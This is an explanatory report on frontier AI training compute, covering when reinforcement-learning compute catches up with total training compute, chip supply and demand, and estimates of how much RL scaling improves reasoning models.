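Developers can get around the limit. Epoch AI thinks that, with enough engineering, they can add new chips in the middle of a run. They can also reuse an existing base model. xAI's chart shows the same pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4, so xAI probably built Grok 4 on the base model it already had. If so, only the RL stage had to fit into the months between the two releases, though Grok 4's total compute includes both stages.

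### The largest run and the best model

The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which for much of 2024 and 2025 did not produce the best models. In September 2025 Epoch AI pointed out that most leading models of the two and a half years since GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have risen more than fiftyfold over that period. Some developers did train much larger models, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4. Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from rival companies, and the newsletter Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

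GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier, even though OpenAI had used about a hundred times more for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. RL on a smaller base model was a cheaper way to get a better product, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same RL to GPT-4.5, which it had already trained.

Epoch AI's answer is that OpenAI was short of time and of compute for experiments. Every rollout takes more compute on a bigger model, which slows down the testing of RL recipes, and people also have to design and collect the training tasks. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and many people had expected something called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled RL on the smaller model as far as it could in the time available. Even so, the whole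 project probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 had, counting experiments as well as the final run.

OpenAI also didn't have enough chips to continue its pattern of hundredfold steps, since the next one would have required a run of about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that such a run would have occupied about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed the chips for customers and experiments. By his arithmetic, a hundredfold step every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold a year, while one every three years requires about fivefold growth, which is roughly the trend.

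The ceiling is less firm because some of the best models used much less compute than the largest runs. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of its figure for Grok 4. A developer in that position can keep scaling RL after it fills half the run by growing the whole run up to tenfold, to the size of the largest. It can do this only once, and if RL compute keeps growing tenfold every four months, the extra compute lasts about four months.

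### Did GPT-6 reverse the drop?

Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because RL would soon be too large a part of the run to scale up with little extra compute. In September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also gave reasons it might be wrong, such as a shortage of pretraining data or RL environments.

The prediction came true. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and told reporters that it came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The evidence doesn't show whether Epoch AI was right about the reason. Asked whether Astra had a new pretraining run, Brockman declined to discuss internal details (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).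 On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, RL and alignment but doesn't say how the compute was divided among them.

OpenAI gave no FLOP figure either, but the chip count allows a rough estimate. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive identified the chips as the Grace Blackwell model, which performs up to about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months and 1.2 × 10^27 in six. That is roughly one to two and a half times Grok 4's total.

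Fourfold growth from Grok 4 would have put the frontier at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. On these assumptions, Astra used between a quarter and half of that. The estimate would be higher if the run was longer, used many more than 100,000 chips, or was partly in 8-bit arithmetic. It would be lower if the run included a lot of RL, which has poor utilisation. Still, if the trend is holding, a record run at the company with the most compute should not be this far below it.

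In mid-2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, although fourfold annual growth implied a run four times larger by then. Either nobody had finished such a run or nobody had disclosed enough for Epoch AI to count it. The compute figure for Grok 4 is also uncertain; Epoch AI warns that it rests largely on public statements by xAI that are often vague.

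The most likely successor is Grok 5. SpaceX stated in its stock-market filing, quoted by the AI blogger Willison (2026), that in May it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, its second data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, the most of any known data centre. Staying on trend would require a run of roughly 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, which would take all of Colossus II about three months at 30% utilisation. That is physically possible, but only just, and SpaceX rents part of the site to Anthropic.

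The compute capacity of single sites has been growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Lee (2025) calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). He expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, which is about a tenfold rise in two years, or a little over threefold a year. To stay on a trend of fivefold growth a year, a developer has to use more of each site, train for longer, or spread a run over several sites, which is less efficient.

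OpenAI's biggest run also didn't give it an undisputed lead. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, against 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Astra came first on Epoch AI's index, with 166 to Fable's 164.

### How much a developer could move into one run

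Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and the shares that Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax were also below a quarter. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. In principle, this leaves a lot of room for final runs to grow. A company that raised the share from 10% to 30% would triple its final run without renting more chips, which is equivalent to nine or ten months of growth at fourfold a year. Raising it to 50% would be equivalent to about fourteen months.

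Astra, the largest run in OpenAI's history, seems to fit the old pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips equal about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of that stock, which left most of the chips free for other work. If half the stock was used for R&D, the run took a bit under a third of the R&D chips while it lasted, and a smaller share over a full year. OpenAI's fleet also grew during 2026, which lowers the share further.

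Denain and Wu's comparison gives some reason to doubt that companies could move much of their compute from experiments to final training runs. Their three companies had very different R&D compute budgets, from $141 million at MiniMax to $5 billion at OpenAI. MiniMax spent a higher share on final runs than the others, partly because of Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo, its share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. Z.ai spent about as small a share on final runs as OpenAI did, even though it trails the frontier and so should have been able to copy what works and skip many experiments. This suggests that experiments are hard to cut, though Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies can't settle the question.

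Cutting experiments to enlarge an RL run also means committing more compute to a method the developer has tested less. This is a particular risk for RL because its recipes are newer than those for pretraining. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, arguing that a developer should be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run.

### Chip supply and paying customers

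Once a developer has used up that room, its training runs can grow only as fast as its stock of chips. The leading companies' stocks have grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which roughly matches the trend in training runs. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and each dollar buys more computing power every year. Money does not look like the immediate obstacle, at least for Anthropic, the company studied in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

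OpenAI's R&D compute has grown more slowly than its total compute, however. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold rise. Allowing for chips that did about 1.5 times as much work per dollar, R&D compute grew less than threefold in a year when OpenAI's whole fleet quadrupled. The rest of the growth went to serving customers. If final training runs are a steady share of R&D compute, they would also have grown less than threefold.

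Worldwide supply is growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The largest developers can outgrow the industry for a while because they hold a minority of its chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their stock every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. They may get there sooner. The world's stock tripled in 2025, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle towards 2.5-fold as well. At that rate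 the two companies would reach 80% in about three years.

After that, quadrupling training compute every year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres each year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, the leaders' total compute and RL compute would both grow at about the pace of the chip industry.

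Meanwhile, customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to serve tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. New hardware helps a little, since chips have lately improved faster at generating tokens than at raw arithmetic. But Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in 2026.

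Higher prices make a large training run more expensive even for a company that owns its chips, because it could rent them out instead. SpaceX, for example, reports in the filing Willison quotes that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at its two Memphis data centres, including the one where it was training Grok 5.

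## When the two growth curves meet

In May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released o3, Josh You of Epoch AI combined the two growth rates into a forecast. His argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1 and released it four months later.
2. If developers keep making jumps like that one, RL compute will grow tenfold every few months.
3. The RL compute of the best reasoning models is below the compute frontier, but probably not by many orders of magnitude.
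4. Total training compute grows about fourfold a year, and RL compute is part of it.

RL compute will soon reach the frontier of total training compute, "perhaps within a year", and will then grow only about fourfold a year.

Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might also slow down when the two growth curves meet. That assumes extra compute has caused most of their improvement, and he wasn't sure it had. Better data or algorithms might have caused most of it instead.

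The premise about growth is the shakiest, and You himself stated it as an "if". He listed several ways RL could stall early. Developers might not be able to find, write or generate enough varied problems. RL might not carry over well to areas less clear-cut than maths and coding. Developers might also need so many parallel experiments, to learn which problems and reward methods work, that RL never scales as far as the trend suggests. Any of these would delay the meeting of the two curves or prevent it.

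He was also unsure what to count. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning serves some of the same purpose as RL, but he left it out because he thought RL was probably the main driver at the frontier. He thought it very likely that o3 was not the limit, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic who could see the next models were confident of scaling further.

### Calculating the date

RL compute and total training compute are both straight lines on a logarithmic axis, so the date they meet depends on three numbers. G is the gap between RL compute and the frontier today, in orders of magnitude. τ is the number of months RL compute takes to grow tenfold. g is the factor by which total training compute grows each year.

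Each month RL compute gains 1/τ orders of magnitude and the total gains log10(g)/12. The gap closes at the difference between them, so the two lines meet after

t = G / (1/τ − log10(g)/12) months

Josh You took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, as a rough level for the leading reasoning models, and put the frontier of total training compute somewhat above 10^26, a gap of about 2.2 orders of magnitude. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months (τ = 4), it gains 0.25 orders of magnitude a month, while total training compute, growing fourfold a year, gains 0.05. The gap then closes by 0.20 orders a month, and the curves meet after about 11 months, in April 2026. If the gap is three orders of magnitude, about the largest Josh You thought likely, they meet after 15 months, in August 2026.

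The table gives the number of months for other values. Total training compute grows fourfold a year in every column except the last.

| Gap (G) | τ = 3 | τ = 4 | τ = 5 | τ = 4, total growing sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 orders (30-fold) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2.2 orders (170-fold) | 8 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 orders (1,000-fold) | 11 | 15 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 orders (10,000-fold) | 14 | 20 | 27 | 22 |

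In the second row, the curves meet almost four months later if RL compute takes five months to grow tenfold instead of four. A gap ten times larger would add five months. Raising the growth of total training compute from fourfold to sixfold, the full range of Epoch AI's uncertainty, adds less than one month because the total grows so much more slowly than RL compute. You's range of three to five months for τ gives dates from January to August 2026. A footnote in which he expected convergence "by 2026" fits that range only if it means some time during the year.

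### How wide was the gap?

The gap was the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, and You's figure for it was unreliable. DeepSeek's later disclosures put R1-Zero's RL compute 20 to 100 times lower than the estimate behind that figure. With the lower values, the gap was 3.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude, and RL compute would have reached the frontier 18 to 21 months after May 2025, between November 2026 and February 2027.

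But R1 was only a stand-in for o3. Judging from comparable models, o3's RL used somewhere between roughly 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. If so, the gap was one to three orders of magnitude, and the curves would meet after 5 to 15 months. The starting level that You used was far too high for R1, but it is within the plausible range for o3.

The 10^26 FLOP figure at the other end of the gap was a lower bound. The largest run by then was Grok 3, which The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* names as the example above that level. Grok 3 probably used about three times as much, which adds half an order of magnitude to the gap and a little over two months to the time before the curves meet.

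*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in the same month, estimates a much smaller gap. He guessed that o3's RL had taken about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, which left room for about 30 times more RL with the chips companies already had. He also expected total training compute to grow more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, because spending on the largest runs was growing about 2.6-fold and computing power per dollar about 1.35-fold. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, then on his numbers the curves would meet about seven months later, in December 2025. The smaller gap accounts for almost all of the difference from You's date. Using 4.5-fold growth, the Epoch AI figure he thought too high for the future, would delay his date by about ten days.

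Some of the disagreement over the gap is about units, since You counted FLOP and Greenblatt counted chip time, which RL uses inefficiently. But if RL did only a fifth as much arithmetic per chip-hour as pretraining, Greenblatt's guess would still imply about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for o3, nearly seven times You's starting level.

Both figures are at best informed guesses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests a wide gap, describing RL as a small fraction of total training cost in the early days of o1 and o3. Chip time equal to GPT-4's entire pretraining run would not have been a small fraction of the total for a model of o3's size. However, the article also says that public data on RL scaling is limited, and it gives no number for the fraction.

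### What convergence means inside a training run

The meeting-time formula doesn't account for RL compute being part of the total. On the date it gives, RL would take up the whole run and leave nothing for pretraining, so growth in RL compute has to slow before then.

RL's share of the run determines how soon. Suppose RL has a share s of training compute, and the developer multiplies RL by k while leaving pretraining alone. The whole run then grows by a factor of

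1 − s + ks

When RL compute increases tenfold (k = 10), the required growth in total training compute depends heavily on RL's starting share. The last column shows how long that growth would take at fourfold a year.

| RL share before | Whole run grows by | RL share after | Equivalent growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 9% | Under 1 month |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 53% | 6 months |
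| 50% | 5.5 times | 91% | 15 months |
| 90% | 9.1 times | 99% | 19 months |

On the RL trend, RL compute grows tenfold every four months. When RL uses 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total. When it uses 10%, the same increase nearly doubles the total, which takes longer than four months to grow that much. When RL uses as much compute as the rest of training, the total needs more than a year of growth to allow another tenfold increase.

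RL therefore starts to limit pretraining well before parity. At the central values, RL grows five times as fast as the run on a logarithmic scale, 0.25 orders of magnitude a month against 0.05. When RL reaches a fifth of the run, its compute is growing by as much as the entire run's, so pretraining has to stop growing. If both trends continued, RL would go from a fifth of the run to half in about two months and would take up the whole run a month and a half later. In You's case, pretraining would stop growing around the start of 2026, parity would come around the end of February, and pretraining would disappear in April.

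Once RL uses half of a developer's training compute, shifting more compute from pretraining can increase RL compute only a little further. Raising the RL share from 50% to 90% of a fixed total multiplies RL compute by 1.8 and cuts pretraining compute by 80%. At a growth rate of tenfold every four months, RL compute grows that much in about a month. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

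Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million to train. If xAI's launch chart means that half the chip time went into RL, another tenfold increase in RL compute would bring the total to about 1.35 billion H100-hours and $2.7 billion. That run would have taken about nine months on all 200,000 chips then at Colossus, which is roughly the longest run that makes economic sense. xAI would have needed a much bigger data centre to repeat its five-month jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

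Ord used this arithmetic to argue in November 2025 that cheap scaling was nearly over. He estimated that RL's enormous growth until then had at most doubled the total cost of training, and that the models after GPT-5 might get "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL. But by his own account, a hundredfold increase would have been expensive. It doubles a run's total compute if RL starts at 1% of it, and multiplies the total by ten if RL starts at 9% and by about fifty if RL starts at parity (50%). If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were as near parity as he thought, only a tenfold increase could have been fairly cheap, and only for a company whose RL share was closer to 10% than 50%.

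On Epoch AI's utilisation figures, a chip does about half as much arithmetic in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining, so the curves meet about a month and a half later in FLOP than in chip time. If it does only a fifth as much, as token prices suggest, the delay is three and a half months. Chip time matters more for convergence because chips are the resource that runs out, and a company can reach that limit while its RL share in FLOP still appears to leave room for growth.

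### The forecast against the record

In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that post-training compute could not keep growing at its current rate for "much more than a year", which points to late 2026. You had earlier suggested a date around that spring. Checking either date independently requires data on RL's share of training compute over time, and only a few developers have disclosed any.

The earliest claim of parity was xAI's Grok 4 chart, shown in July 2025, two months after You's forecast was published and nine months before its central date. RL had already reached about a tenth of pretraining for Grok 3 that February, a much smaller gap than the two or three orders of magnitude You assumed for the leading models. But the chart probably shows chip time, and Grok 4 may still have been well short of parity in FLOP.

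DeepSeek scaled up RL much more slowly. RL and the related data work for R1 took about 5.5% as many chip-hours as pretraining V3. Nearly a year later, in late 2025, the company's V3.2 model had a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The actual share could be somewhat higher, but if RL had grown tenfold every four months, it would have passed pretraining several times over by then. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American rivals, which may explain part of the lag, and its case shows that developers don't have to follow the trend.

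The best evidence for OpenAI is Epoch AI's wide range of estimates for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Even at the low end, where RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute would bring the two to parity if pretraining compute stayed the same. OpenAI would have reached parity in December 2025 if RL compute grew tenfold every four months, or in April 2026 if it grew tenfold every eight months. Parity could have come later if OpenAI also increased pretraining compute, as it may have done for GPT-6 Astra.

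Industry analysts described companies moving in this direction but did not measure how far they had got. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote that companies readily spent billions of dollars on pretraining and would spend many billions more on RL. In a follow-up, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that the labs were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL" and that this was producing major gains.

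Cursor is the clearest case of a developer past parity. Its Composer 1.5, whose post-training took more compute than its pretraining, came out in February 2026, the month of parity implied by You's numbers. After Composer 2.5, Cursor began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If RL was most of the 85% of Composer 2.5's compute that Cursor added after the base model was trained, the company could not increase RL compute much further by changing the split, so a bigger run was the obvious next step.

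But Cursor was not at the frontier. Composer 2.5 probably took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP in all, about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total, so Cursor could make one tenfold jump in compute with a partner's chips, while OpenAI could not. Cursor's RL compute could no longer grow much faster than its total compute, but that total was still far below those of the largest runs. The dates therefore agree partly by luck, because You's forecast was about the frontier and Cursor reached parity on a base model of modest size.

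The evidence supports You's forecast fairly well on the level of RL compute but provides almost no information about the slowdown. RL did go from a minor part of training to half or more at some developers within about a year. For the largest developers, the most reasonable guess for the date of parity is between late 2025 and mid-2026, at least in chip time, because GPT-5 was at most about a tenfold increase from parity. None of them has confirmed this. Greenblatt's date of December 2025 fits the same evidence about as well as You's April 2026, so we can't tell which of them was right about the gap.

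Testing the slowdown would require two successive RL compute figures from a frontier developer already past parity. If that developer increased RL compute tenfold again within a few months without a matching jump in total training compute, the argument would be wrong.

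## What more reinforcement-learning compute buys

Whether convergence matters depends on how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from RL compute. The evidence is two charts from OpenAI, Ord's calculations from them, and a few experiments on much smaller models. Each tenfold increase in RL compute seems to have raised scores on a mathematics test by a steady amount, about half as much as letting the model think ten times longer.

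### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, has two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. The model had one attempt per question. Compute is on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rises smoothly in both plots.

Ord noticed that accuracy climbs more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute. In the o1 plots, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold. The chart from o3's launch extends the RL line to a ten-thousandfold range, over which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

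If RL moves the score half as far per order of magnitude, it needs twice as many orders of magnitude to move it equally far:

equivalent RL multiple ≈ (inference multiple)²

Ten times more RL compute improves scores about as much as three times more inference, and matching a hundredfold increase in inference takes 10,000 times more RL compute. The measured slopes are slightly more favorable to RL than this rule. At 15.5 to 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 to 7,000 times more.

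Percentages have a ceiling, which could distort a comparison of slopes. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, have no upper limit. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the odds from one to four (20%) to four to one (80%), which is a factor of 16, or four for each tenfold increase. A tenfold increase in RL compute doubled the odds. Since four is two doublings, the slope for inference is still twice the slope for RL compute, as Ord found using percentages. The choice of scale does affect extrapolation. Starting from o3's 88%, another tenfold increase in RL compute would give 103% on the straight line and about 94% if the odds kept doubling.

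Ord tested the rule on pairs of released models. o3, trained with ten times o1's RL compute, needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, as the rule predicts. But part of that saving may have come from other improvements, so threefold is closer to an upper limit on the gain from the extra RL compute. GPT-5 has the same advantage over o3 on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. But this comparison can't be used to test the rule, because Ord used the rule to infer GPT-5's RL compute.

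Results from other models also support the inference half of the rule. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes from 20% to 80% on a mock AIME with about a hundred times more inference, and so do several families of OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Ord notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off sooner or climb more slowly.

The benefit of more inference also depends on how a developer uses it. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per question, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scorer ranked 1,000 attempts. Using a thousand times more inference on repeated attempts therefore multiplied the odds of a correct answer by less than five. Based on the slope of OpenAI's chart, a thousandfold increase in RL compute would have multiplied them by about eight. The rule that inference beats RL applies to longer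 thinking but not to this kind of repeated sampling.

The RL slope comes from one mathematics exam with 15 questions per paper, and Ord knew of no OpenAI RL training curve for any other benchmark. OpenAI also didn't say whether it held the length of o1's answers constant along the RL curve. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its training. If o1's did too, part of the gain attributed to RL came from longer answers.

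### Better training or longer answers

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to measure how much the first reasoning models gained overall, and how much of the gain came from training. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark score, using models from one family that had no reasoning training. They then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute it would take to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model the reasoning model was probably built on.

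On GPQA Diamond, o1 improved on GPT-4o by about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Across several models and three benchmarks, the central estimate was equivalent to about a tenfold increase, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. The actual increase in training compute was probably under 20%.

Ho and Berg found that reasoning training and longer answers contributed roughly equally to the gain. They compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first with extended thinking off and then with it on. They assumed that Anthropic had built the newer model by adding reasoning training to the older one.

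But Ho and Berg acknowledged that even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord corrected for this by plotting the reasoning model's score against tokens and measuring how far the older model fell below that line at its own answer length. He counted that distance as the gain from training and the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer answers.

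| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's split is the better guide to what a customer gets for the same money. The Mock AIME figure is probably too extreme, because a straight line fits poorly so near the bottom of the scale, but he found that the training gain was still much the smaller of the two when he used S-shaped curves.

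Neither split shows that Anthropic could have achieved the gain in the second column without RL. The older model could not make good use of answers up to 30 times longer until RL trained it to. The first round of RL was well worth doing under either split, because it produced both gains for perhaps 1% more training compute, although the longer answers then took more compute each time someone used the model.

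These figures cover only that first round. The split for a further tenfold increase is much harder for outsiders to estimate, because each new release also includes improvements unrelated to RL compute.

### The million-fold estimate

Ord then asked how much RL compute it would take to match the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. His estimate has three steps:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute.
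2. A hundredfold increase in training compute gives about the same improvement as a thousandfold increase in inference. He took this from Andy Jones's 2021 study of scaling in board games and from a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI.
3. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so a thousandfold increase in inference corresponds to a million-fold increase in RL compute.

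Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is sensitive to small errors because they affect exponents. If a hundredfold increase in training were worth 300 times more inference instead of 1,000, the estimate would fall from a million to 90,000. Using the ratio of slopes measured on o1's charts, 0.55 instead of exactly 0.5, would lower the original million to about 300,000.

The second step is the weakest. Both of its sources predate reasoning models, and Jones studied AlphaZero, a program that uses extra inference compute to search through possible moves. A language model that writes a longer chain of thought may trade training compute for inference compute at a quite different rate.

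Ho and Berg's work offers a rough check on Ord's conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were up to 30 times longer than its predecessor's, which the second step of the conversion equates to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's central estimate for the early reasoning models was also tenfold. The range around that estimate is wide, so the match is weak support, but the conversion could easily have failed the check.

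A jump made with RL alone would also take a million times as much RL compute. Ord calculates that, starting from Grok 4, xAI would have to replace every GPU in its 200,000-GPU data centre with five data centres of the same size, then use five years' worth of the world's electricity. Even if the true figure were a hundred times smaller, RL would still be a very inefficient substitute for pretraining once it takes up most of a run's compute.

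### One bit per rollout

Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL scales badly because the model receives so little feedback.

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, so that is the most the model could learn from it. A model that has already learned a lot can guess much of the next token from context, so Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. That is at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining.

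The gap widens as tasks get longer. In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt. At that length, training with a pass-or-fail grade would yield less than a millionth of a bit of information per token.

One bit is the maximum. If the model succeeds with probability p, the information in the result is

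H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

which equals 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.08 at p = 0.99. Very hard problems are therefore a poor source of feedback, as are the easy ones a model needs to practise to become reliable. With the 16 attempts per question that DeepSeek used, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail all 16 about 98% of the time and learn nothing. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, estimate that it might need 10,000 or more attempts per problem for a stable update.

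The number of bits of feedback is a bad predictor of how much a model improves. R1-Zero got at most one bit from each of its 5.3 million rollouts, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. V3's pretraining provided some 8 million times more, at 3 bits a token. Yet R1-Zero's feedback was enough to raise its AIME score fivefold. A little feedback can improve a model a lot if the model already has the skills and only needs to learn which of them to use.

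In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter base model, on 48,000 maths problems and compared its solutions before and after. On 240 test questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16, but those strategies may not be new, since 16 samples can easily miss a rare one.

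The trained model also usually got more maths problems right on the first try but solved fewer when given 1,024 tries, which suggests that it had stopped trying some approaches that occasionally worked. On BoxNet, by contrast, a planning task that the base model nearly always failed, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% given 1,024 tries.

Low information per rollout also can't explain a shallow slope by itself. If the model learned the same small amount from every rollout, RL would need a fixed multiple of the compute that a better-informed method needs. On a logarithmic axis, a fixed multiple moves the curve sideways without flattening it. The curve would flatten only if the information per FLOP fell during training. This happens when rollouts get longer, so Ord's explanation probably accounts for some of the slope, but nobody has measured how much.

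Developers can also use more compute to get more feedback. Ord mentions giving partial credit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), rewards for the final outcome take little compute but give weak feedback, while models that grade intermediate steps require extra inference compute. The on-policy distillation that DeepSeek adopted for V4 gives the model a signal at every token, but the teacher models first had to learn their skills through ordinary RL.

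Ord admits that his argument may "carry a lot less weight" than it first seems to, since it gives only an upper limit on learning, and one bit of information about success may be worth more than one bit about the wording of an internet comment. He guesses that because RL provides so little information, it can make a model very good at what it practises but does less for everything else.

The evidence is mixed on whether RL improves only the skills it trains. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Google's Gemma the same maths training, and both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Epoch AI compared released models and found that reasoning brought essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks in its collection, and a gain of more than five points on most of the others. Those models had much broader training than one set of maths problems, and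 benchmarks tend to use closed, checkable questions, which suit RL. So skills learned through RL do spread to other tasks, but developers can't reliably predict which ones.

### Predicting a run from its first half

Ord had to read his slopes off another company's charts. Khatri and colleagues ran the experiments themselves, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and asked whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. They fitted this curve:

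R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- C is the RL compute spent so far, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the pass rate at that point, the share of attempts that are correct on problems kept out of training.
- R0 is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steep the climb is.

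In the longest run, B was about 1.7, which means a model makes 2% of its eventual gain by a tenth of Cmid, half by Cmid, and 98% by ten times Cmid. Going from 20% to 80% of the gain takes only about five times as much compute.

That is a far quicker rise than the one on OpenAI's charts, where accuracy climbed steadily over four orders of magnitude of compute. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same roughly 53,000 maths problems. The results probably differ because OpenAI kept adding new or harder problems as it scaled up, so that its straight line joins several S-curves. If so, more compute alone wouldn't have produced the line.

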